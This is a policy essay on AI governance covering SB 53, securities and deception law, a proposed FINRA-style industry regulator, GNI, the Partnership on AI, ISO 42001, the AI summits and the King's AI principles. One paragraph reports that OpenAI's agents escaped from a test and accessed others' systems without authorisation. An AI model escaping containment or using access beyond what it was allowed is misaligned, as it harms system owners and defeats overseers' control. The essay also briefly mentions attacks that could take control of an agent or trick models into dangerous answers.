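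Deception law fits safety frameworks less well than it fits privacy policies. Few people read a developer's framework before choosing a chatbot, so the FTC would have a stronger case over a safety claim in an advertisement or a sales pitch. Even without a broken promise, the FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

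Securities law gives investors their own remedies. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November, is liable for important false statements in its offering documents, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. But courts often dismiss claims over general statements, such as a company's commitment to safety, because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. Securities law also protects only people who lose money on shares, so it does not help those injured in an accident. And a developer can comply with it by telling investors that its safeguards are weak.

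The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies on California law rather than on a promise. The state's computer-crime law lets victims sue over unauthorised access to their systems, and another state law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and most offences under the computer-crime law require the defendant to have acted knowingly, which may be hard to show for a company whose agents escaped from a test.

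A developer's broken promise could still help victims in a negligence case, where they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If the company's own framework describes a precaution, that is evidence that it knew about the risk and considered the precaution practical. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to put less in their frameworks.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

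The main objection to laws that enforce a company's own promises is that the company chooses what to promise. This objection came up in California's first public dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 required so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

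Higher fines would not necessarily help, because they can discourage developers from making specific promises. Suppose a specific promise is worth 3 to a developer because it makes customers trust the company more, and the developer sees a one-in-five chance of breaking it. If the fine for a breach is 10, the expected fine is 2, so the promise is worth making. If legislators double the fine, the expected fine rises to 4, and the developer is better off writing something vague. Google's withdrawal from the fact-checking commitments suggests that companies reduce their promises when a law is about to give those promises more force.

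Legislators can respond by penalizing vague promises too. In the same example, suppose a company that makes only a vague promise loses 5 because regulators question it more closely. With the higher fine, the specific promise leaves it 1 worse off and the vague one 5 worse off, so it will choose the specific one. The EU code works somewhat like this, because it requires measurable risk levels and a company that refuses to sign can expect more questions. Most of the leading Western developers accepted those terms, although many had written much vaguer frameworks for themselves. They may have signed partly because they expected the AI Office to be lenient.

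SB 53 provides a weaker version of the same remedy. It requires large developers to publish a framework that addresses a list of subjects, and to give reasons for any significant change. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the framework. These rules make it easier to catch a company in a lie, but they do not ensure that its precautions are adequate. Someone other than the developer has to set a minimum standard for that, as the EU's experts did and as private bodies would under SB 813, a California bill.

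There has been too little enforcement so far to show how developers respond to penalties. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. Neither the AI Office nor the FTC had announced a penalty against a frontier developer over these incidents. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the safety incidents and staff complaints it receives, the law firm ZwillGen notes, but the summaries will not identify the developers involved.

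## Could an industry body with legal powers police AI developers?

California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, and the EU had outside experts write a common code. Developers could instead write binding rules together through a self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a government agency. American stockbrokers already work under one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary both took FINRA as a model for frontier AI.

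### One rule, from draft to penalty

A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities for customers, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget, which Thomas (2026) put at $1.3 billion in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. That is almost as large as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Public governors, who have no significant business ties to member firms, outnumber industry governors on the board. In the latest vote for industry seats, small and large firms each voted for candidates from firms of their own size, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

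Brokerage firms have to inspect their own branch offices. FINRA (2026) reported that in June its board approved a proposal on remote inspections for filing with the SEC. The public can comment on such a proposal, and it becomes a rule only if the SEC approves it, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC (2026) describes a change to FINRA's fees that took effect on the day the agency received it.

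Suppose the SEC approves the rule and a firm then records inspections it never carried out. FINRA's examiners ask for the firm's files and find the gaps. FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer work as a broker, whereas a developer could leave September's White House accord and keep selling its models.

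The electricity grid has a similar body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Power companies founded it in 1968 and for decades followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards, and in 2005 Congress made compliance compulsory.

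### What the companies asked for

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his proposal in April 2026. Congress would require every frontier developer to join an SRO and would create an agency to supervise it. If a new model scored above a threshold in a test of biological-weapons risks, its developer would have to complete more tests before release. If the developer released the model without completing them, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer. Every developer would face the same rule, so none would fall behind by obeying it. The law would also exempt developers' cooperation through the SRO from antitrust rules.

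In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, but only Google's plan called for an industry body. The table compares these plans with the positions of Meta and Microsoft. It draws mainly on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | Who would oversee developers? | Could anyone block a release? | What outside checks would there be? |
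|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency | Yes, perhaps only through a court | Independent evaluators who publish their reviews |
| OpenAI | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the main tester | Its agenda leaves this open | Independent audits |
| Google | An industry-funded body under a federal agency | Developers would certify their own compliance | Yearly audits with confidential reports |
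| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator | Yes, by refusing a licence | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No new overseer; developers would give the government early access during training | No | None mentioned |

The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Anthropic (2026) set out several ways to do it, from fines to a ban on releasing further models, and suggested that legislators could begin with a lighter version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency with the power to block models from the first day, a firmer position than the one in the company's paper. Meta argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

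Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would have auditors begin by checking whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and the report would not be public. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, introduced the plan for Google and called the audits "voluntary". A company risks little by asking for regulation while Congress is unlikely to pass any, so none of these papers is strong evidence of what a company would accept in practice.

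The following month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further than Google's paper. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan.

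Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers had complained about the government's improvised interventions that summer. Officials had used export controls against Anthropic and had persuaded OpenAI to change a model before releasing it. The usual theory is that companies regulate themselves to avoid a law, but here they also wanted a predictable process in place of sudden orders.

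Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. By early December no such body existed, and Congress had not passed a law to create one. The administration was relying on the voluntary September accord.

### What the Frontier Model Forum lacks

In the April article, Thomas suggested building the SRO out of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It helps members coordinate how they manage risks, for example by sharing warnings.

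The Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervisor. If its staff believed a member was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it, but they could not demand the test results, fine the company or stop the release. xAI, one of the developers with the poorest safety grades, was not a member when Thomas wrote. The Forum resembles NERC before 2005, but it has had much less time to develop detailed standards.

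### Who would join, and who would be in charge?

Training computation is the easiest test of who must join. Google and Thomas (2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*) would both start with developers of models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's figure, and later switch to a test of what models can do. Anthropic would start at 10²⁵ but include only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Any fixed threshold will miss developers that reach the same abilities with less computation, so someone has to keep revising it. Thomas would have the supervising agency do this, because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. Google would allow the industry body to do it, which carries that risk.

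Choosing the supervisor is harder. The SEC has overseen SROs since 1934 but knows little about biological weapons or hacking. CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, has more relevant expertise, and Thomas would build the new agency around it. But Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

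An industry body tends to be only as strict as it must be to keep the government out, so a weak supervisor would probably mean weak rules. Thomas accepts that an SRO left alone would write only the minimum the law required. The energy commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem but, by his account, cannot punish an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would give the AI agency both powers, so it could set a deadline for a rule and write its own if the SRO's was poor.

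In April Thomas wanted every member company to have a seat on the board, but by July he preferred a few industry governors elected by the developers, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. (FINRA then had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) Each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so that the industry would respect the people judging it. That rule would also give the industry a veto. On a board with seven independent governors and five from the industry, three industry governors could block any candidate they thought too strict.

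Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that it depended less on any single developer. The SRO could then pay engineers around $1 million a year, far more than a government agency can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that industry money should pay only for shared testing equipment, not for writing the standards. It also warned that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

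Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Under Thomas's plan, American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The agency would keep a register of open models that had passed its tests, and a business using one would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. This would reach most companies, but not a determined individual with a downloaded copy. It also wouldn't reach a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

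### What could start without a new law

Only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding, but Thomas thinks the president could act sooner by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. The developers would draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then refuse to buy models from any developer that did not follow them. Losing federal contracts would be a real penalty, although a developer with enough private customers might accept it.

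Stock exchanges could also police AI developers, because they are already self-regulatory organizations (SROs) under the SEC. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the agency. The standards would require a yearly independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to the press release *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 2026). But companies can choose which exchange to list on, so a developer that disliked the standards could list elsewhere.

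The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but said the plan needed a clear path to compulsory ones. NERC's history supports his view, since its voluntary period lasted more than three decades and ended only after a disaster. A law could reduce the risk of a similar delay by setting the date on which Hassabis's 30-day review would become compulsory.

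### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Critics worry most about capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. FINRA can expel a small broker without most investors noticing. An AI body might have only a dozen members, and expelling one could take away a product that millions of people and businesses use every day, so members would have less reason to fear expulsion.

Thomas replies that a dozen companies are also easier to watch. Bernard Madoff could hide an enormous fraud among thousands of brokers, whereas officials and the public could examine each AI developer closely. Thomas also doubts that developers would use the rules to keep out competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. But Axios pointed out that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than companies with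 large legal and security teams.

His reply is stronger on finding violations than on punishing them. An agency may know that a developer has broken a rule and still hesitate to shut down a company that the government relies on. Suspending a single model is a more believable threat, as Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that works for securities lawyers identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. According to The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*, FINRA brought 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more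 than the year before, while its total number of disciplinary actions fell. This may be because small firms break more rules. But if FINRA does find large firms harder to discipline, an AI body would have the same difficulty with nearly all its members.

The worst failure came under FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. Two years later, the SEC found that the predecessor had failed to oversee the market adequately and had let dealers exercise undue influence. The SEC ordered it to give the public a larger role in running the organization.

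FINRA now wants to reverse part of that reform. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, though it would keep a public majority on its audit committee. FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest. That argument is reasonable for Nasdaq, but brokers still have an interest in lenient rules. Congress could write an AI body's independent majority into the statute so that the body and its supervisor could not remove it on their own.

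A government agency would not necessarily do better. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite repeated warnings. Thomas notes that the SEC has compared SROs with other designs and consistently concluded that SROs' expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture.

### How much power can a private body have?

The US Constitution limits Congress's power to give private bodies authority over companies that object. Courts generally allow such bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials make the final decisions. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas accepts there is a serious case for relying on private experts in AI, but warns that supporters may not fully recognise the constitutional barriers or the recurring failures of earlier schemes, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

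In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a recent case described in an August article from the Cato Institute, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. This limit could also affect an AI body. It might receive a model 30 days before release and discover on the 27th day that the model can help design a dangerous virus. If courts treated a blocked release like an expulsion, a government agency would have three days to review the decision to block it. Congress could set short deadlines for such reviews and specify which safeguards must apply in the meantime.

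The article argues that more government control makes an SRO easier to defend in court but takes away some of the speed that was supposed to justify it. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun" behind the door and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much closer control over SROs.

Cato's article proposes dividing the work among several small private bodies, each under an agency that knows its field, such as health or cybersecurity. Only public officials could punish a company or keep a model off the market, or at least they would promptly review any private body's decision to do so. That should be easier to defend in court. However, a general-purpose model can pose both biological and cyber risks, so its developer would answer to several bodies, and all of them might miss a risk that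 fell between their fields.

Morgan (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, makes a broader objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. He argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. This is his group's position in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, not a court ruling. Even if courts accepted it, Congress could still assign enforcement to properly appointed officials, as Anthropic's plan would.

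### Could an SRO crowd out other regulation?

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also warned against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The 2008 financial crisis illustrates the danger of relying on private judgments. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage investments they were selling, and many with top grades turned out to be nearly worthless. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to AI companies paying for their own evaluations.

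Thomas partly agrees with Steele. His SRO would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and would leave problems like job losses and copyright to other laws. But Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* points out that choosing which harms deserve a special regulator is itself a way to influence policy.

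An SRO could replace stronger rules if Congress created it in exchange for overriding state laws. Thomas expects a bargain like this, because companies want one national standard and supporters of safety rules want them to be enforceable. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own plan. If Congress set aside California's and New York's laws before the SRO had written any rules, developers could temporarily have fewer legal duties than they do now.

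### Licensed verifiers

Different developers could answer to different private bodies. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private companies to make developers achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies but could choose which.

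Competition might lead private verifiers to develop better and cheaper tests, but it would also reward leniency. Suppose one verifier takes eight weeks and rejects one model in five, while another takes two weeks and rejects one in fifty. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second, unless officials can discover that it is passing dangerous models and take away its licence. Thomas objects that officials would have to run their own tests to find this out, duplicating the verifiers' work. This objection is not decisive, because officials could retest only a sample of models, which would cost much less than retesting all of them.

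Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. An evaluator would then gain less by pleasing its client. An SRO could use the same method. Its members would pay into a common fund and have no say over who examined them.

California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, would set up a voluntary form of licensed verification. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and developers that passed their checks could gain some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop developers from racing, because the ones in the greatest hurry can stay out.

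The reward, protection from lawsuits, is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 1,000 sees a 1% chance of causing damage of 10,000. The expected damage to the public is 100, but the developer's expected loss from lawsuits is only 10. It would therefore refuse to pay 20 for verification in return for complete protection from lawsuits, even if the checks were certain to prevent the disaster.

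## Have multistakeholder bodies for AI changed what developers do?

Scholars, campaign groups and investors have a larger role in several other bodies than they would in a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO). No law backs these bodies, and a company can leave at any time, so they have to rely mostly on persuasion.

The strongest multistakeholder design comes from the internet sector. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese police information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao. American legislators held hearings and introduced a bill to restrict such cooperation. In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo joined human rights groups, academics and investors in founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship.

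### How GNI inspects its members

An outside assessor examines each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two or three years, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. Under GNI's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), companies choose their own assessors, but only from organizations that GNI's board has accredited. The assessor must confirm that no secrecy agreement restricts what it can report to the board. For a year after the assessment, it cannot seek a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it.

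The assessor reads the company's policies and then studies cases, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions. The board, which includes companies, academics, campaign groups and investors, then decides whether the company is "making good-faith efforts" to follow the principles and is improving over time. If not, the board can require corrective steps, place the company under special review or expel it. The White House accord has no comparable system of assessment and sanctions.

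In the 2021/22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and studied 88 cases at 11 companies, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). They studied an average of eight cases per company, while a large company may receive thousands of government demands a year. All 11 companies passed, as did all five in the 2015/16 round (Global Network Initiative, 2016). Outsiders cannot tell whether every member behaves well or the test is easy to pass, because the full assessments are confidential and the test measures effort and improvement, not whether the company handled each demand properly.

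Independent evidence is mildly favourable. Ranking Digital Rights' *Governance* (2019) scored 24 technology and telecoms companies on how well they disclosed their oversight of users' rights. Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) got all the top scores, and Microsoft, a member, scored more than 80%. Apple and Samsung, which were not members, scored 32%.

But the comparison overstates GNI's effect. One of the six indicators credited companies for engaging with outside groups, ideally by joining a body like GNI, so membership itself could raise a company's score. A French law already required Orange, another high scorer, to assess its human rights risks. Members were also no more likely than other companies to offer users a good way to complain and obtain redress. And companies that took these rights seriously may have been more willing to join.

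Later scores suggest that GNI membership does not guarantee continued progress. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) gave Microsoft the top score of 50%, the same as three years earlier. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are not GNI members, improved the most, which the index attributed to a Chinese regulatory crackdown and pressure from international investors. But they said nothing about government demands for censorship or user data, which GNI members have promised to be accountable for.

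Several non-profit members lost patience with the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left in 2013 after Edward Snowden's revelations. EFF said that companies could not tell other members about secret government surveillance, and that even an independent audit would not uncover it. GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the first assessors also had trouble seeing everything they wanted, partly because companies invoked lawyer-client confidentiality.

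The NYU Center for Business and Human Rights and Human Rights in China (HRIC) also left GNI in 2016. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called for a credible and transparent way to evaluate companies. HRIC left to put its resources elsewhere, but it credited GNI with valuable policy work and with pressing governments to be more open (HRIC 2016). Such influence on governments is easier to see from outside than any change at the companies.

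In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, the kind of project that had led to GNI's creation. Employees protested, members of Congress objected, and Google dropped the project. GNI may have pressed Google in private, but the publicly known pressure came from others.

GNI also has an easier task than an equivalent body for AI safety would. A company that resists a government's demand for data often pleases its customers and has campaigners' support, whereas a developer that delays a model for safety tests disappoints its customers and helps its rivals. So far GNI has had little chance to show how much it could influence the newest developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft were due for assessment in the round that began in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

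### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Apple joined soon afterwards, and the partnership now has more than 100 members, many of them universities and non-profits. It publishes recommendations, which members may ignore, and it has no equivalent of GNI's assessors.

The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had seen no sign that talking to campaigners there changed how the companies behaved. It also wanted to ban some uses of facial recognition, a ban the partnership was not going to demand of its own members.

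The partnership has done more on AI-generated media. In 2023 Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok and others backed its guidelines on labelling such material and agreed to publish accounts of how they applied them. Outsiders can examine these accounts, but the companies write them. Companies also kept their promise on labelling better than any other in the White House pledge of the same year, so the guidelines may have added little to what the companies were already doing.

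The partnership's advice on releasing models would have constrained some members more. In October 2023, the partnership recommended that developers start with staged releases and restricted access for frontier models before considering whether to let anyone download them. In July 2024, Meta released its largest Llama model for anyone to download. Meta could argue that the model matched the best existing ones rather than advancing the frontier. The partnership had no procedure for judging that argument and no penalty to impose if it found the argument wrong.

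### A certificate for managing AI

International standards come with outside checks. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organizations published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. National delegations of company staff, academics and officials wrote it. To earn a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier then checks that it has done so. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate.

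The certificate is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Suppose one developer allows at most one in 1,000 attempts to get dangerous advice from its model to succeed, and another allows one in ten. Both can pass if they have documented their reasons and follow their procedures. Responsible Care's auditors also certified chemical companies' management systems, with no detectable effect on pollution.

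Large customers can still give developers a reason to follow the standard. If a bank buys only from certified suppliers, a developer that has never kept proper records of its risks will have to start keeping them to sell to that bank. This is a real burden, but a modest one for a company that already sells to banks.

European officials did not think ISO/IEC 42001 was enough to satisfy the AI Act. The standard helps an organization manage various risks, including those to its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies therefore began writing a separate standard for the Act.

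### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits brought together heads of government and heads of AI companies. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) described how attendance widened in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of them work for GNI, so they have a professional interest in broad participation.

| Summit | Who came | What developers promised | What governments did |
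|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Mainly rich countries' officials and technology companies | To let governments test models before release | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Mainly rich countries' officials and technology companies | To publish safety frameworks | Several agreed to link their AI safety institutes |
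| Paris, February 2025 | More campaign groups, but still mostly Americans and Europeans | No new joint pledge on severe risks | About 60 countries signed a statement; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A much more global group | To publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | Dozens of countries, including China and the United States, signed a general declaration |

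The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks is the clearest case of a summit changing what developers did, since several companies published their frameworks within days of the deadline. The New Delhi promises reflected the concerns of countries whose languages AI companies had neglected. But companies also had a commercial reason to make their models work well in Hindi, since this attracts Indian customers, and Anthropic had already been publishing data on how people use its models for a year.

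The summits also helped build up government testing. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) at Bletchley. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that the British institute and its American counterpart had found in their products. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of one of its agents. Anthropic redesigned part of its defence against attempts to trick its models into giving dangerous answers.

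Those are concrete changes, and they probably make users safer. They are weaker evidence that the summits govern developers, because both companies had invited the testers and wanted to fix the flaws. Britain had also set up the institute's predecessor months before Bletchley, so the testing might well have happened without a summit.

The summits had more influence on governments. Other countries created their own institutes, and governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio. Officials in countries with no AI laboratory can now consult a common account of the evidence instead of relying on companies' briefings, but any effect on developers depends on what those officials do next.

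### The King's principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together in September 2026 at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording of ten principles, which it published at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed, alongside academics, officials and campaigners. It does not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though it mentions "other major technology companies".

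News reports disagree about whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling the companies signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the five-page text has no list of signatories or means of enforcement. Ditchley's announcement refers only to contributors, and the OpenAI executive it quotes "welcomed" the principles, which is not a promise to follow them. Without a list, a company that ignores the text can say it only took part in the discussions.

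Nobody checks compliance either, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out. Most of the principles are too broad to check anyway. For example, a developer could not tell from "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" whether to delay a particular model.

Some of the detail is more demanding. Under the text, humans would decide whether to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom, and people should be able to appeal to a human over the most serious decisions in areas such as health and justice. But armies, courts and hospitals make most of these decisions, so the main burden would fall on them. A developer could help by refusing to sell a system for fully automatic sentencing.

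Thesis9 assessed the principles when they were one day old, too soon to expect them to have changed a product. It suggested that campaigners and journalists could later quote them against a company that, for example, designed a product to manipulate children. This would work better if the company had signed the principles.

### The UN, Washington and Beijing

The United Nations lets every country take part, including those the early summits left out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and campaign groups met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Dialogue and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The agenda covers safety, human rights, AI's opportunities and the gap between rich and poor countries.

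Neither body can impose a rule on a developer. Before the first meeting, Pielemeier and colleagues warned that the UN's internet process had produced few tangible results. They wanted the Dialogue to obtain ambitious commitments and track whether companies and governments kept them. In September, an article published by Global Network Initiative still described the discussion as "trapped in artificial silos".

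The United States has rejected this approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government opposed "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members. American companies can still attend, but they have little reason to expect a UN norm to become American law. European law is more likely to bind them.

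China's government supports the UN process and has proposed a world AI organization of its own. Chinese developers have been harder to involve. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 and left in 2020, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework two years later.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Much of this resembles the Western pledges, but the companies did not promise to publish danger thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one.

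DeepSeek signed but had still not published a framework in 2026. The companies may do more in private. Chinese regulators can also require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. This gives the state a direct way to make developers comply, though its rules focus heavily on political content.

### Groundwork or cover?

Defenders of these bodies expect them to establish shared facts, give poorer countries a voice, and develop norms that legislators can adopt. They do not usually expect the bodies to stop a dangerous release. There is some evidence that legislators do adopt such norms. The EU's AI Act takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, and California's law requires the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul. But it was the law that then required developers to do something new.

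Critics reply that companies gain respectability from these meetings while giving up very little. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but, according to Thesis9, told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. Demis Hassabis praised the principles for looking "beyond regulation", according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He had proposed compulsory testing of frontier models that July, which counts against reading his remark as an attempt to steer attention away from regulation.

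The charge that voluntary bodies provide cover is most serious if a government holds back from legislating because such a body seems to be dealing with the problem. That has not happened in Britain so far. Four days before the palace reception, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement for leaders to ratify at their summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The summit is in November 2027, which Burnham himself considers too long to wait, and any agreement would need the support of the American government, which has rejected global rules.
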